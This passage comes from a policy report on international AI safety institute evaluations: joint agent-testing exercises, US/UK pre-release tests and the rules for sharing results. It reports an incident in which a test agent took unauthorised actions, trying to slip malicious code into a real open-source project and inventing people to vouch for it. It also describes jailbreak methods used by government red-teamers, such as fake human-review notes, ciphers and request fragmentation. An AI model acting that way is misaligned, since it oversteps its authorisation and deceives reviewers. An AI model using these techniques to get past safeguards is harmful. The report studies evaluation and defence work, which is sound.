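The members then combined the results in one statistical model, using HiBayES, software that UK AISI had built for analysing evaluations. In outline, the statistical model adds up separate influences on the chance that an agent solves a task:

chance of success = task and benchmark + AI model + temperature + token limit + tools + instructions + (AI model × temperature)

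The sum is on a transformed scale that keeps the predicted chance between 0 and 1. The last term lets temperature affect one AI model more than the other. Each task belongs to a benchmark, so its estimate also draws on how the agents did on similar tasks. This keeps a few lucky attempts from counting for too much.

Success depended most on the choice of benchmark. At a temperature of 1.0, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts at Intercode and 10.5% at Cybench, and Model F in 56.5% and 8.2%. Changing the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect on success. Two institutes that used the same benchmark with different instructions would therefore probably have reported similar scores, while two that used different benchmarks with the same instructions would have seemed to disagree seriously.

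Temperature did affect one of the models, but Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which. In their statistical analysis, Model E got worse at higher temperatures and Model F stayed the same. Their list of key findings, which UK AISI repeated on its website, says the opposite. The labels in the key findings are probably swapped, because a separate analysis also found a decline for Model E, whose average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures.

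The difference between the models may also come from a setting that the baseline didn't cover. Model F could sample only from a short list of the most likely next tokens. Model E had no such limit, so at a high temperature it could pick much less likely tokens.

Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and running ten attempts instead of five barely reduced the uncertainty. Removing the Python tool had little effect on the success rate because the agents found other ways to run Python. But on Intercode, Model F then used 120 times as many tokens and Model E used 13 times as many, an increase that an institute publishing only success rates would have missed.

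Over ten attempts per task, Model F both succeeded and failed on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model E did so on 39. An evaluator who counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded would therefore have reported a much higher score than one who averaged the attempts, as in the earlier practice network example. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider the first measure.

### Sharing out the transcripts

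The institutes also divided the analysis. Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU AI Office read the agents' transcripts, with different teams looking for different behaviours. Canada and Kenya could join in without running any models.

The transcripts showed differences between failures that looked identical in the scores. Model E tended to get stuck, repeating nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in 55.3% of its runs, compared with 3.6% for Model F. Model F tended to give up, abandoning about 40% of its failed runs under the baseline instructions. In a third of its runs, it also tried to use tools that didn't exist. Model E invented tools too, including "boring" and "person in charge", but rarely.

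Faults in the tests caused some of the agents' failures. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment, such as missing files or a lost connection, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one Intercode task, the instructions named the wrong file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Every institute was running the same faulty task, and people found the error by reading the transcripts.

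Dividing the behaviours among teams also made it harder to keep definitions consistent. An automated scan for invented solutions flagged a large minority of the Intercode transcripts. Another part of the analysis used a broader definition of hallucination and found it in 66.4% of Model E's runs and 75.7% of Model F's. Both results could be right, but a reader could reasonably think they conflict. Two teams could have caught the difference early by first labelling the same hundred transcripts.

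### Designing a test and running it

For the July exercise, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks about phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran them on its own platform and graded them by its own rules. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that contributing to an evaluation in this way is very different from being able to carry one out.

Control of a test can be divided into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what a test covers and how to score it, whether by setting the rules of the whole exercise or by contributing tasks within someone else's rules. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, money and model access a test needs. An institute can have either without the other. In July, Kenya had some design authority but no documented model runs, while the EU AI Office ran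 hacking tests that others had designed.

Adan and colleagues went through the published reports on all three joint exercises and recorded what each institute did in each one. This gave 29 records, because the ten members could have taken part three times each and the United States missed the last exercise. Seven records are blank, since the report on the pilot names only its leaders. Of the other 22, Singapore and the United Kingdom have three each and the remaining eight members have two each:

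| Institutes | Led the exercise or part of it | Ran models | Designed new parts, or led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | All three times | All three times | All three times |
| Japan and the United States | Once | Once | Once |
| Australia | Never | Both times | Both times |
| France | Never | Once | Both times |
| South Korea | Never | Once | Once |
| EU AI Office | Never | Once | Never |
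| Kenya | Never | No documented runs | Once |
| Canada | Never | No documented runs | Never |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Canada's institute is one of the two without documented runs. Canada is a rich country, so Adan and colleagues conclude that national income can't fully explain who runs the tests.

They also point out that automated grading in July was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In their view, the people best able to notice the errors had the least control over the grading tools. They call Kenya's part in the exercise "extractive collaboration", their term for cases where outsiders control the infrastructure and most of the design.

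The evidence on languages is weaker than it looks. Kiswahili fits the argument, but Hindi fits less well, because Singapore ran the tests, wrote the grading rules and was also responsible for the Hindi analysis. In February the automated grader disagreed with people most often in Japanese, even though Japan had co-led that exercise and run tests of its own. A simpler explanation for the July results is that AI models learn from less text in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili than in English or French. Adan and colleagues accept that their records can't show that the division of control caused the errors.

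Running the tests centrally also has advantages. A comparison of ten languages has to keep everything else the same, which is easiest with one team and one set of machines. Translation errors had already made the July results less reliable, and nine separate set-ups would have added more variation. The participants also had more influence than the word "extractive" suggests. Their human grades overrode the automated ones, their comments changed how the members ran the July exercise, and the Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors.

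The February prompts are in a public repository and both models had open weights, so Kenya or Canada could have rerun that exercise without asking the leading institutes or anyone else. Kenya's obstacle was more likely a lack of equipment. Adan and colleagues found that its institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but they found no public record of dedicated computing power. The July exercise would be harder to repeat because one of the two agent models in the fraud tests was closed and can be used only through its developer's service.

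Still, an institute learns a lot by running tests. The Kenyan and Canadian institutes may know how to run them, but there is no record that the joint exercises gave them practice. If a leading institute had to stop testing, as UK AISI partly did in 2026, these two would be less ready to take over. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models, under written terms that last several years, and to lead at least one part of an exercise.

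As a less demanding first step, every participant could rerun a sample of the tests in its own language, as Australia and Japan did in February. Singapore could keep its central run for the comparison, and the reruns would check its results. Institutes without enough technical staff could borrow some. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists five outside organisations whose researchers helped with the February exercise, including a national science agency's data unit and a security company.

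Adan and colleagues caution that reports may describe the leaders' work in more detail, so an undocumented role may still have existed. Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen to specialise in languages and analysis, which would be sensible for an institute with skilled linguists and little computing power. In that case, the same table would describe a fair division of labour. The researchers plan to interview participants, which could settle the question when more documents can't.

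### What the exercises covered

| | February 2025 | July 2025 | Neither exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Jailbreaking, privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, hacking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking | Chemical and biological weapons, software research and development, bias, manipulation of users, loss of human control |
| Languages for safety tests | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu | Arabic, Bengali, German, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and many others |
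| Languages for hacking tests | English, with Japanese and Korean translations | English | All others |
| Models for safety tests | Two open-weight | One open-weight, one closed | Models before release |
| Models for hacking tests | One open-weight | Two open-weight | Closed models, models before release |

Institutes may still test subjects that the joint exercises leave out, because they also test alone or in pairs. Chemical and biological weapons are the clearest example. In February 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes named them, along with software research and development, among the areas where sound evaluation matters most. But ten governments with different secrecy rules would find it hard to share the test questions. The omission of bias is more surprising, since Korea AISI listed it among the possible subjects for the July exercise and a public test of it wouldn't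 reveal dangerous knowledge.

The choice of languages depended more on the institutes' staff than on how many people in the world speak each language. Singapore's work on Hindi shows that a member can cover a language from outside the Network if it has the staff. Spanish, German and Portuguese should be easier to cover because all three are official EU languages, but the EU AI Office graded no language in either exercise.

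Adan and colleagues looked for later joint exercises up to October 2026 and found none. In its account of the Seoul meeting, the AI Security Institute mentions no new exercise and says that members will next work on more guidance, especially for agents. The most recent joint evidence on how to test hacking agents therefore comes from two models that succeeded in about one in ten attempts at Cybench. Seah and colleagues warn that their finding about token limits may not hold for more capable models. If a stronger model can use 5 million tokens well, an institute that stops it at 2.5 million will underestimate what it can do.

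## Dividing tests of unreleased models: the United States and the United Kingdom

In April 2024, the American and British institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. By the Network's first full exercise, in February 2025, they had tested two models together before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They reported on both in 2024.

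### The two reports of late 2024

US AISI and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released o1. Both times, the institutes gave the developer their findings before the model's release.

Each time, the institutes' staff first ran trial versions of their tests on a small set of tasks to look for faults that were holding the model back, such as a badly worded prompt. They fixed those faults and then ran the full tests. They also tested several older models to see how much the new one improved on them.

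In the table, the first percentage in each pair is the new model's score and the second is the best score among the older models.

| Subject | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Public multiple-choice questions. Sonnet mostly scored below human experts, and o1 about level with older models. | Tested, but results not published |
| Hacking | 40 public challenges. Sonnet 32.5% against 35%, o1 45% against 35%. | 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On "apprentice" tasks, Sonnet 36% against 29%, o1 46% against 46%. |
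| Software and AI development | Public tasks in improving an AI model. Sonnet 57% against 48%, o1 48% against 49%. | Private tasks. Software engineering: Sonnet 66% against 64%, o1 50% against 67%. General reasoning: Sonnet 47% against 35%, o1 57% against 58%. |
| Safeguards (Sonnet only) | Public jailbreaks, most of which worked | Public and private jailbreaks, which routinely worked |

For biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical laboratory research that PhD-level scientists had also answered. In the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI, Sonnet scored well below the scientists on everything except reading tables from research papers. With software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it beat the scientists on questions about those sequences. UK AISI withheld its own biology findings both times and gave no reason. The only published biology test therefore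 measured research skill, which is quite different from the ability to make a weapon.

US AISI tested hacking with Cybench, the same 40 puzzles that the Network later used in its exercises. Sonnet solved 13 of them (32.5%), one fewer than the best older model. In the o1 tests, each model had ten attempts at each puzzle and needed to succeed only once. o1 solved 18, including three cryptography puzzles that none of the older models solved. Experts from the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cyber defence agency read the transcripts.

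UK AISI's hacking challenges were mostly its own, and experts had graded them by difficulty. Its results for o1 didn't show the gain that US AISI found. On the easier "technical non-expert" tasks, o1 solved 79% and the best older model 90%. On the apprentice tasks, the full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives o1 46%, the same as the best older model, but the summary on the American website gives it 36%. Since 36% was also Sonnet's score in the November summary, someone may have copied it by mistake.

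For AI development, US AISI asked each model to make a small AI system faster or more accurate, and scored it on a scale where 100% was the most improvement that humans had achieved. Sonnet averaged 57% in November. In December, US AISI used Sonnet as one of the older models to compare with o1, but the best score among those models on this test was 49%. Either US AISI left Sonnet out of this comparison or Sonnet's score fell by at least eight points in a month. In UK AISI's hacking tests, no model scored above 36% on the apprentice tasks in November, but one of the same models scored 46% in December. Changes to the agent software or the number of attempts probably explain most of these differences, because the models had hardly changed. One institute's scores from different months are therefore not safe to compare, even on what looks like the same test.

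Both institutes also tried to break Sonnet's safeguards. US AISI combined publicly known jailbreaks with HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and most of the attacks succeeded. UK AISI added jailbreaks of its own and had similar success. The o1 report has no safeguards section. The institutes tested an early version of o1 that lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public version, which probably made such a test pointless. The early version also had trouble using tools, so the institutes built simple ways for the agent to recover from its mistakes. They warned that a version with better tool use might score higher.

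Neither report assessed whether the model was safe to release, and the institutes said so in a disclaimer. They also acknowledged in the o1 report that their error bars don't reflect how much a different agent design might have changed the scores.

### What "separate but complementary" meant

The institutes described their tests as "separate but complementary". Each ran its own tests with its own questions, but they discussed methods and interpretation as they went. They published the results side by side under both names, without combining their scores.

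US AISI and UK AISI both tested every subject, so this was parallel testing as defined earlier. They differed mainly in their material, since US AISI used public tests and UK AISI used mostly private ones. Outsiders can repeat public tests, but a model may have seen the answers in training. Private tests avoid that problem, but outsiders have to trust the reported scores. Having both kinds is better than having two of either. A reader of the American result alone would have thought o1 was better than the older models at all kinds of hacking, but the British result suggests that the gain was mostly in cryptography, or that it depended on which puzzles the testers picked.

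The two institutes' separate tests were not fully independent. Both ran their agents in the same kind of loop, with similar tools and the same temperature. US AISI had rebuilt Cybench to run on agents based on Inspect, UK AISI's software. The tests also shared a weakness in elicitation. Both institutes had only a short time with each model and tuned their Sonnet agents to the two Sonnet versions, so other models may have scored lower than they could have.

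Each institute could have run a sample of the other's hacking tasks with its own agents to measure how often the same model failed the same tasks at both institutes. The published reports contain no such exchange. UK AISI's private tasks may have been too sensitive to send, but anyone could download US AISI's 40 puzzles for free, so UK AISI could have run them all.

### Safeguard work with OpenAI and Anthropic

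UK AISI's list of publications includes no other joint report with the American institute on a single model until July 2026. The two kept working with the same companies, but most of the findings went to the developers. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described about a year of this work. A day later, UK AISI published an account of its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI.

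Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that monitors a model's conversations for jailbreaks and blocks them. The testers started with versions of the model that had no protection, which let them develop an attack and check that the answers were harmful. They then adapted the attack to versions with more and more protection until it worked against the full system. They could see the classifier's scores, so they knew whether a change to an attack had brought them closer to succeeding. They also had Anthropic's internal documents on the safeguards, including lists of known weaknesses.

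The testers found several ways around the safeguards. One, which Anthropic patched, was to add a false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. Others hid harmful requests in ciphers or broke them into harmless-looking fragments. The testers also found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on nearly any request, which led Anthropic to redesign the whole safeguard system. They also built software that automatically refined weak jailbreaks into strong ones.

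This work probably did more for safety than the two reports of 2024, because Anthropic changed its defences in response. It's harder to judge how well the institutes divided the work, because Anthropic chose which findings to describe and credits them to "government red-teamers" without saying which institute found which. An outsider can't tell whether the institutes found different problems or the same ones. If their findings overlapped heavily, one institute could have spent the time on another company's safeguards.

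UK AISI continued to publish its own tests of American models. In November 2025 it reported on whether three Claude models, one of them an unreleased version of Opus 4.5, would act against their users' wishes. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Soon afterwards, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks.

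### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The next joint report concerned Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it as an online service on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before anyone could download the model.

They used two tests. The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model is given a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, step by step. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The most serious result in this test is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved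 this, while the strongest models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test was The Last Ones:

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest American models | 28.5 | Up to 7 attempts in 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 attempt in 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |

Kimi K3's single success matters more than its average because it showed that a model whose weights anyone would soon be able to download could attack a small, badly defended network by itself once it had a way in. The simulated network has no defenders and contains a deliberately planted route, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company. The institutes also found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting these attacks.

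The strongest American models were tested with their developers' safeguards off. The comparison therefore shows what the models can do, and the public versions of the American models would have refused much of the work.

The report is less clear than the 2024 reports about which institute did what. It calls the testers "UK AISI / CAISI" throughout, as though they were one institute. The Last Ones belongs to UK AISI, and the charts carry a credit to the American institute, but neither fact shows who ran the tests. Each institute may have run one test, or both may have run every test. This affects how much readers can trust the results, because each result would have had one tester in the first case and two in the second.

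Even here, the institutes could run only some of their usual hacking tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall skill rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the estimates for other models. UK AISI said it would run its full set of tests on Kimi K3 once the weights came out, but its list of publications to late October includes no separate report on this. The reason may be the pause in its riskiest cyber tests, which it announced within days of the planned release of the weights.

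US CAISI had published on Chinese models before. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model from November 2025, on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and found it a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which CAISI had also tested. Chinese open-weight models are the easiest for the two institutes to report on together. The institutes don't need the developer to give them access, they have no company secrets to protect, and American officials are unlikely to object if a British institute tests a Chinese model. Each of these conditions is harder to meet for the most capable models, which are American.

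### Which developers each institute can reach

Both institutes depend on agreements with companies, and their lists differ. US CAISI has had partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and updated the two older agreements.

UK AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft on 5 May, the date of the Axios story. It had signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind the previous December, and it already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. It has not announced an agreement with xAI. One could exist unannounced, but if there is none, then of the two institutes only the American one can test xAI's models before release.

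The American government's own review also has a gap. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported in August that the White House's security review would cover only closed models. American companies such as Meta and Nvidia would release their open-weight models without a review, although early testing matters most for such models.

An agreement with a company also gives an institute less than it seems to, because the company's own government can overrule it, as happened twice in 2026.

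### The export-control order of June 2026

In mid-June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order under export-control law, which limits foreigners' access to American technology. In response, Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the models' hacking skills had raised fears in Washington and on Wall Street. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the government had barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

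About two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few partners the government had approved. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that this was "not our preferred long term model". An executive order from earlier that month had described a voluntary process in which companies would show the government their models 30 days before a wider release. OpenAI executives said no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

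The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* describes weeks of negotiations before Anthropic's models came back at the start of July. The order's rule against foreign nationals would cover a British government tester, though the order wasn't aimed at UK AISI. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that the institute still got to test Mythos 5, even though the American government had restricted that model to selected American organisations. The institute must have received an exception, which could end without notice.

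### Why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI

In early September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Anthropic's public explanation was short. Its launch announcement, which Stan quotes, said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the American government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The Cabinet Office told the Financial Times only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall. The institute's director, Henry de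 Zoete, later acknowledged that it had not had access to the model.

Two explanations fit the timing. The first is pressure from Washington. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked for British testing to wait until American agencies had finished theirs. A senior official defended the request and said it "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1.

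The second explanation is the accident in UK AISI's own tests, which the institute had disclosed a month earlier. It involved the previous Mythos model. Ticong reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human reviewer rejected the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs as having gone beyond what the testers intended. Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests after the incident, and could reasonably have hesitated to put a stronger model in the same test environment.

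The evidence suggests that UK AISI lost access because of Washington more than because of the incident. Anthropic's announcement mentioned the American government but not the incident, and British access returned when the White House changed its mind. The official's remark about an existing policy is harder to explain, because UK AISI had tested earlier Anthropic models before their release. Perhaps the policy let UK AISI test after the American agencies, which had previously finished early enough for it to do so before release. The incident may still have contributed by making it easier for Anthropic to agree.

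Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately for the decision to change. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed it, and Butcher writes that UK AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment, according to its story in The Straits Times. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days of lost access, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic, because news of the missing Mythos 5.1 test had come out by 9 September, at least 32 days before the Telegraph report.

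By 11 October, American organisations had been using Mythos 5.1 for more than a month. With access restored, UK AISI could still examine the model, but it could not make up for the tests it had missed before the launch, when its findings might have influenced the release. Its list of publications to late October includes no test of Mythos 5.1.

The order in which two governments test a model matters even when both get it. In 2024 the American and British institutes worked during the same limited period of access. If American agencies go first, the British institute has less time to test, because the company wants to launch and no law makes it wait. An agreed date for both institutes to receive the model would prevent this, whichever reports first, but neither government has announced one.

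### The December 2026 cyber range and the missing American result

The UK regained access to OpenAI's models. UK AISI got early access to GPT-6.2 Astra and tested it between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. AISI published the results on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The test was the institute's new cyber range, Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many of the usual recommendations for good security. Unlike earlier ranges, including The Last Ones, it has no planted route for the model to find. UK AISI spent five months designing and building it with SpecterOps, a security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

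| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed theories about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. De Zoete wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The results have limits because OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no defenders were watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers had planned.

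The times in the table also show how a short period of access can affect a result. UK AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for four days. If the model was as slow as GPT-6 Astra, one typical run would have taken nearly half of that time. An institute can run many copies at once, but if it finds a fault in its set-up on the third day, it has no time to start again. As models learn to work for longer without help, a few days of access will allow less testing.

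OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for hacking, its highest level. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, explains that a model at this level can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. UK AISI's tests support that rating, but for GPT-6 Astra the support came three months after the model's public release.

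No American counterpart to the Zero Energy results appears to be public. American agencies have probably tested both models, since US CAISI has an agreement with OpenAI and the White House has insisted on looking at new models first. But the administration doesn't publish the findings of its own reviews, and US CAISI's public reports on particular models since 2025 have mostly concerned Chinese ones. In 2024, readers could compare the American and British hacking scores for o1 and see that they differed, but only one score is public for GPT-6.2 Astra.

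An American test of GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy would be useful because the model failed every time, but a tester with other tools or a larger budget might have got it to succeed. Repeating the test on GPT-6.2 Astra would add little, since that model has already broken in. It would be more useful to test how well GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards hold, because OpenAI's customers use the model with them on and the Zero Energy test left them off.

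## Sharing classified and proprietary results

Any American findings on GPT-6.2 Astra could help UK AISI even if nobody publishes them. Whether one government can pass such findings to another depends on what it wants to share, because different people control the model, the test questions and the results.

### Who controls what

Institutes and developers rarely publish their access agreements, so the last column of this table gives the rules that normally apply. A particular deal may differ.

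| What an institute might share | Who usually controls it | Harm from a leak | Rules that bind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer | Rivals could copy it, and criminals could use a version without safeguards | Access agreement, trade-secret law, sometimes export controls |
| Company documents, such as safeguard designs | The developer | Rivals would learn how the company works, and attackers where to look | Access agreement, trade-secret law |
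| Test questions | The institute, or whoever wrote them for it | Some contain weapons knowledge, and a model trained on them would score too well | Classification for the most dangerous, contracts for some others |
| Elicitation methods | The institute, unless they draw on company information | Criminals could get more out of models already on sale | Mostly the institute's own judgement |
| Vulnerabilities | The institute and the developer | Attackers could use them until the developer fixes them | Access agreement, sometimes classification |
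| Scores | The institute, within the limits of its access agreement | Rivals would learn how good an unreleased model is | Access agreement, classification for some cyber tests |
| The judgement drawn from the scores | The institute's government | The company could lose customers, and adversaries would learn what worries the government | Government policy, classification, originator control |

An access agreement is a contract, so it binds only the parties that signed it. If an agreement let UK AISI show its results to other British departments, UK AISI would still have to ask the developer before telling the Canadian institute anything. Thurnherr points out that if an institute shares too widely, companies could stop giving it information. Neither the British nor the American institute can compel them to start again.

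Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It can bind people who never signed a confidentiality agreement, such as an official at another institute who knowingly passes on a leaked document.

A government classifies information when it decides that a leak would harm national security. Only people with a clearance and a need for the information may see it, and disclosing it to anyone else can be a crime. A developer can't lift the restriction, even if the information concerns its own model.

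Intelligence services also follow a rule called originator control, under which the agency that supplied a secret must approve any further sharing. If American intelligence warned Britain about a weakness in a model, British officials could act on the warning but would need American permission to tell France.

Sharing a single result can require several permissions. Suppose UK AISI tests an unreleased American model with classified questions about nerve agents. To share the transcripts with Japan, it would need the developer's consent under the access agreement and the British government's consent because the questions are classified. If the questions drew on American intelligence, it would also need the US government's consent.

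Export controls can block the sharing of a model even when everyone else agrees to it. The June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models also shut out foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The damage from a leak also depends on how much access the testers had. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers who see the probability a model gives each possible next word may be able to work out its size and design. Testers who can retrain a model or study its safety filters learn how to get around its protections. An evaluator who works with several companies might also unintentionally carry one company's know-how to another.

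Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with nondisclosure agreements, temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where testers read documents on site. They also argue that testers with less access are more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

### Thurnherr's two questions

When the Network first met, its members promised to share research and the results of their own evaluations "as appropriate". Thurnherr's 2025 framework is an attempt to work out what the British and American institutes should consider appropriate. They had better access to AI companies than other members did, so they had more to share and more to lose. For each kind of information, Thurnherr asks two questions:

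1. Could it be sensitive or proprietary?
2. Could it advance AI capabilities, or increase national security risks, if it leaked?

If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information with the Network by default. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might share it with a particular ally. If an answer is unclear and neither is yes, they should decide case by case. Applying the questions gives three tiers:

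- **"No Brainers"**: standards for evaluation and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, testing software, and lessons about how to run an institute.
- **The "Gray Area"**: early research, detailed evaluation methods, risk forecasts, and test results shared after a model's release.
- **"High Trust" information**: results shared before release, access to unreleased models, companies' proprietary information, and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

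A test result therefore moves from "High Trust" to the "Gray Area" on the day the model comes out. This makes commercial sense because rivals gain most from a result while the model is still secret, but that is also when a warning is most useful to an ally.

Thurnherr weighs the risks of sharing against three benefits: consensus, trust and greater capacity at other institutes. Early warning gets little weight, mainly in a remark that reports of cyber incidents could help other institutes prepare for the misuse of a stolen model. If early warning counted as a fourth benefit, the case for sharing some results from unreleased models with at least a few allies would be stronger.

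Thurnherr expects the framework to need frequent changes. If institutes gained the power to demand information, for example, they would depend less on companies' goodwill. The EU's AI Office now has that power, so it could share more without losing its access, although developers' trade secrets would still need protection.

### Matching the detail to the audience

The Canadian institute's July 2026 guidance bases what evaluators share on who will receive it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the government department that houses the institute, identifies three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse a model. Trusted actors, such as governments and the Network's members, can get more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need every detail of a vulnerability to fix it.

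ISED's default is to be as open as possible. An evaluator who can't publish a set of dangerous questions should still describe how experts wrote and checked them, and could add invented examples. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and report their uncertainty. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right might score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions.

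ISED recommends keeping a large part of each test set private, even if the questions aren't dangerous, because models may learn public questions in training. It suggests that Network institutes could store the private questions. Every institute that receives a copy makes a leak more likely, so the institutes would have to weigh that risk against the chance to replicate each other's work.

The developers' own proposal covers only biology. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for leading AI companies, and its *Issue Brief* reports what member firms think evaluators should disclose. The proposal also has three tiers, for the public, trusted networks and private recipients, but it marks many entries as dependent on the result. For instance, a harmless headline score can be public, while a score that confirms a new biological threat may be too sensitive.

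The frameworks treat the same information differently:

| Information | Thurnherr | ISED | Frontier Model Forum (biology only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of a test | Share with the Network by default | Public | Public |
| Result from an unreleased model | Keep from the Network, perhaps tell an ally | No separate rule | Headline result usually public, details for trusted networks |
| Dangerous test questions | Decide case by case | Vetted recipients who need them | Trusted networks or private recipients |
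| Method of a successful jailbreak | Decide case by case | Developers and trusted government bodies, including Network members | Private recipients until the developer fixes the problem or a set time passes |

The sharpest disagreement is over jailbreaks. ISED would let an institute send the method securely to other Network members, so ten governments could hold it. The Forum would limit it to people who need it for a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator and national security agencies. It would let trusted networks know only that someone can exploit a model, not which model or how. Each position suits the organization that proposed it, since a small institute in the Network gains a lot from other members' methods, while a developer wants as few people as possible to know how to break its product.

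The Forum's advice is also inconsistent about naming models. In one place, the Forum suggests that evaluators can name a model that is already public, since outside experts may then help reduce the risk. In another, it advises against publishing that a particular model has an exploitable weakness if doing so could greatly increase biological risk. An evaluator who knows of an unfixed weakness in a public model could therefore cite the Forum either for naming the model or for withholding its name.

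### Channels for secret results

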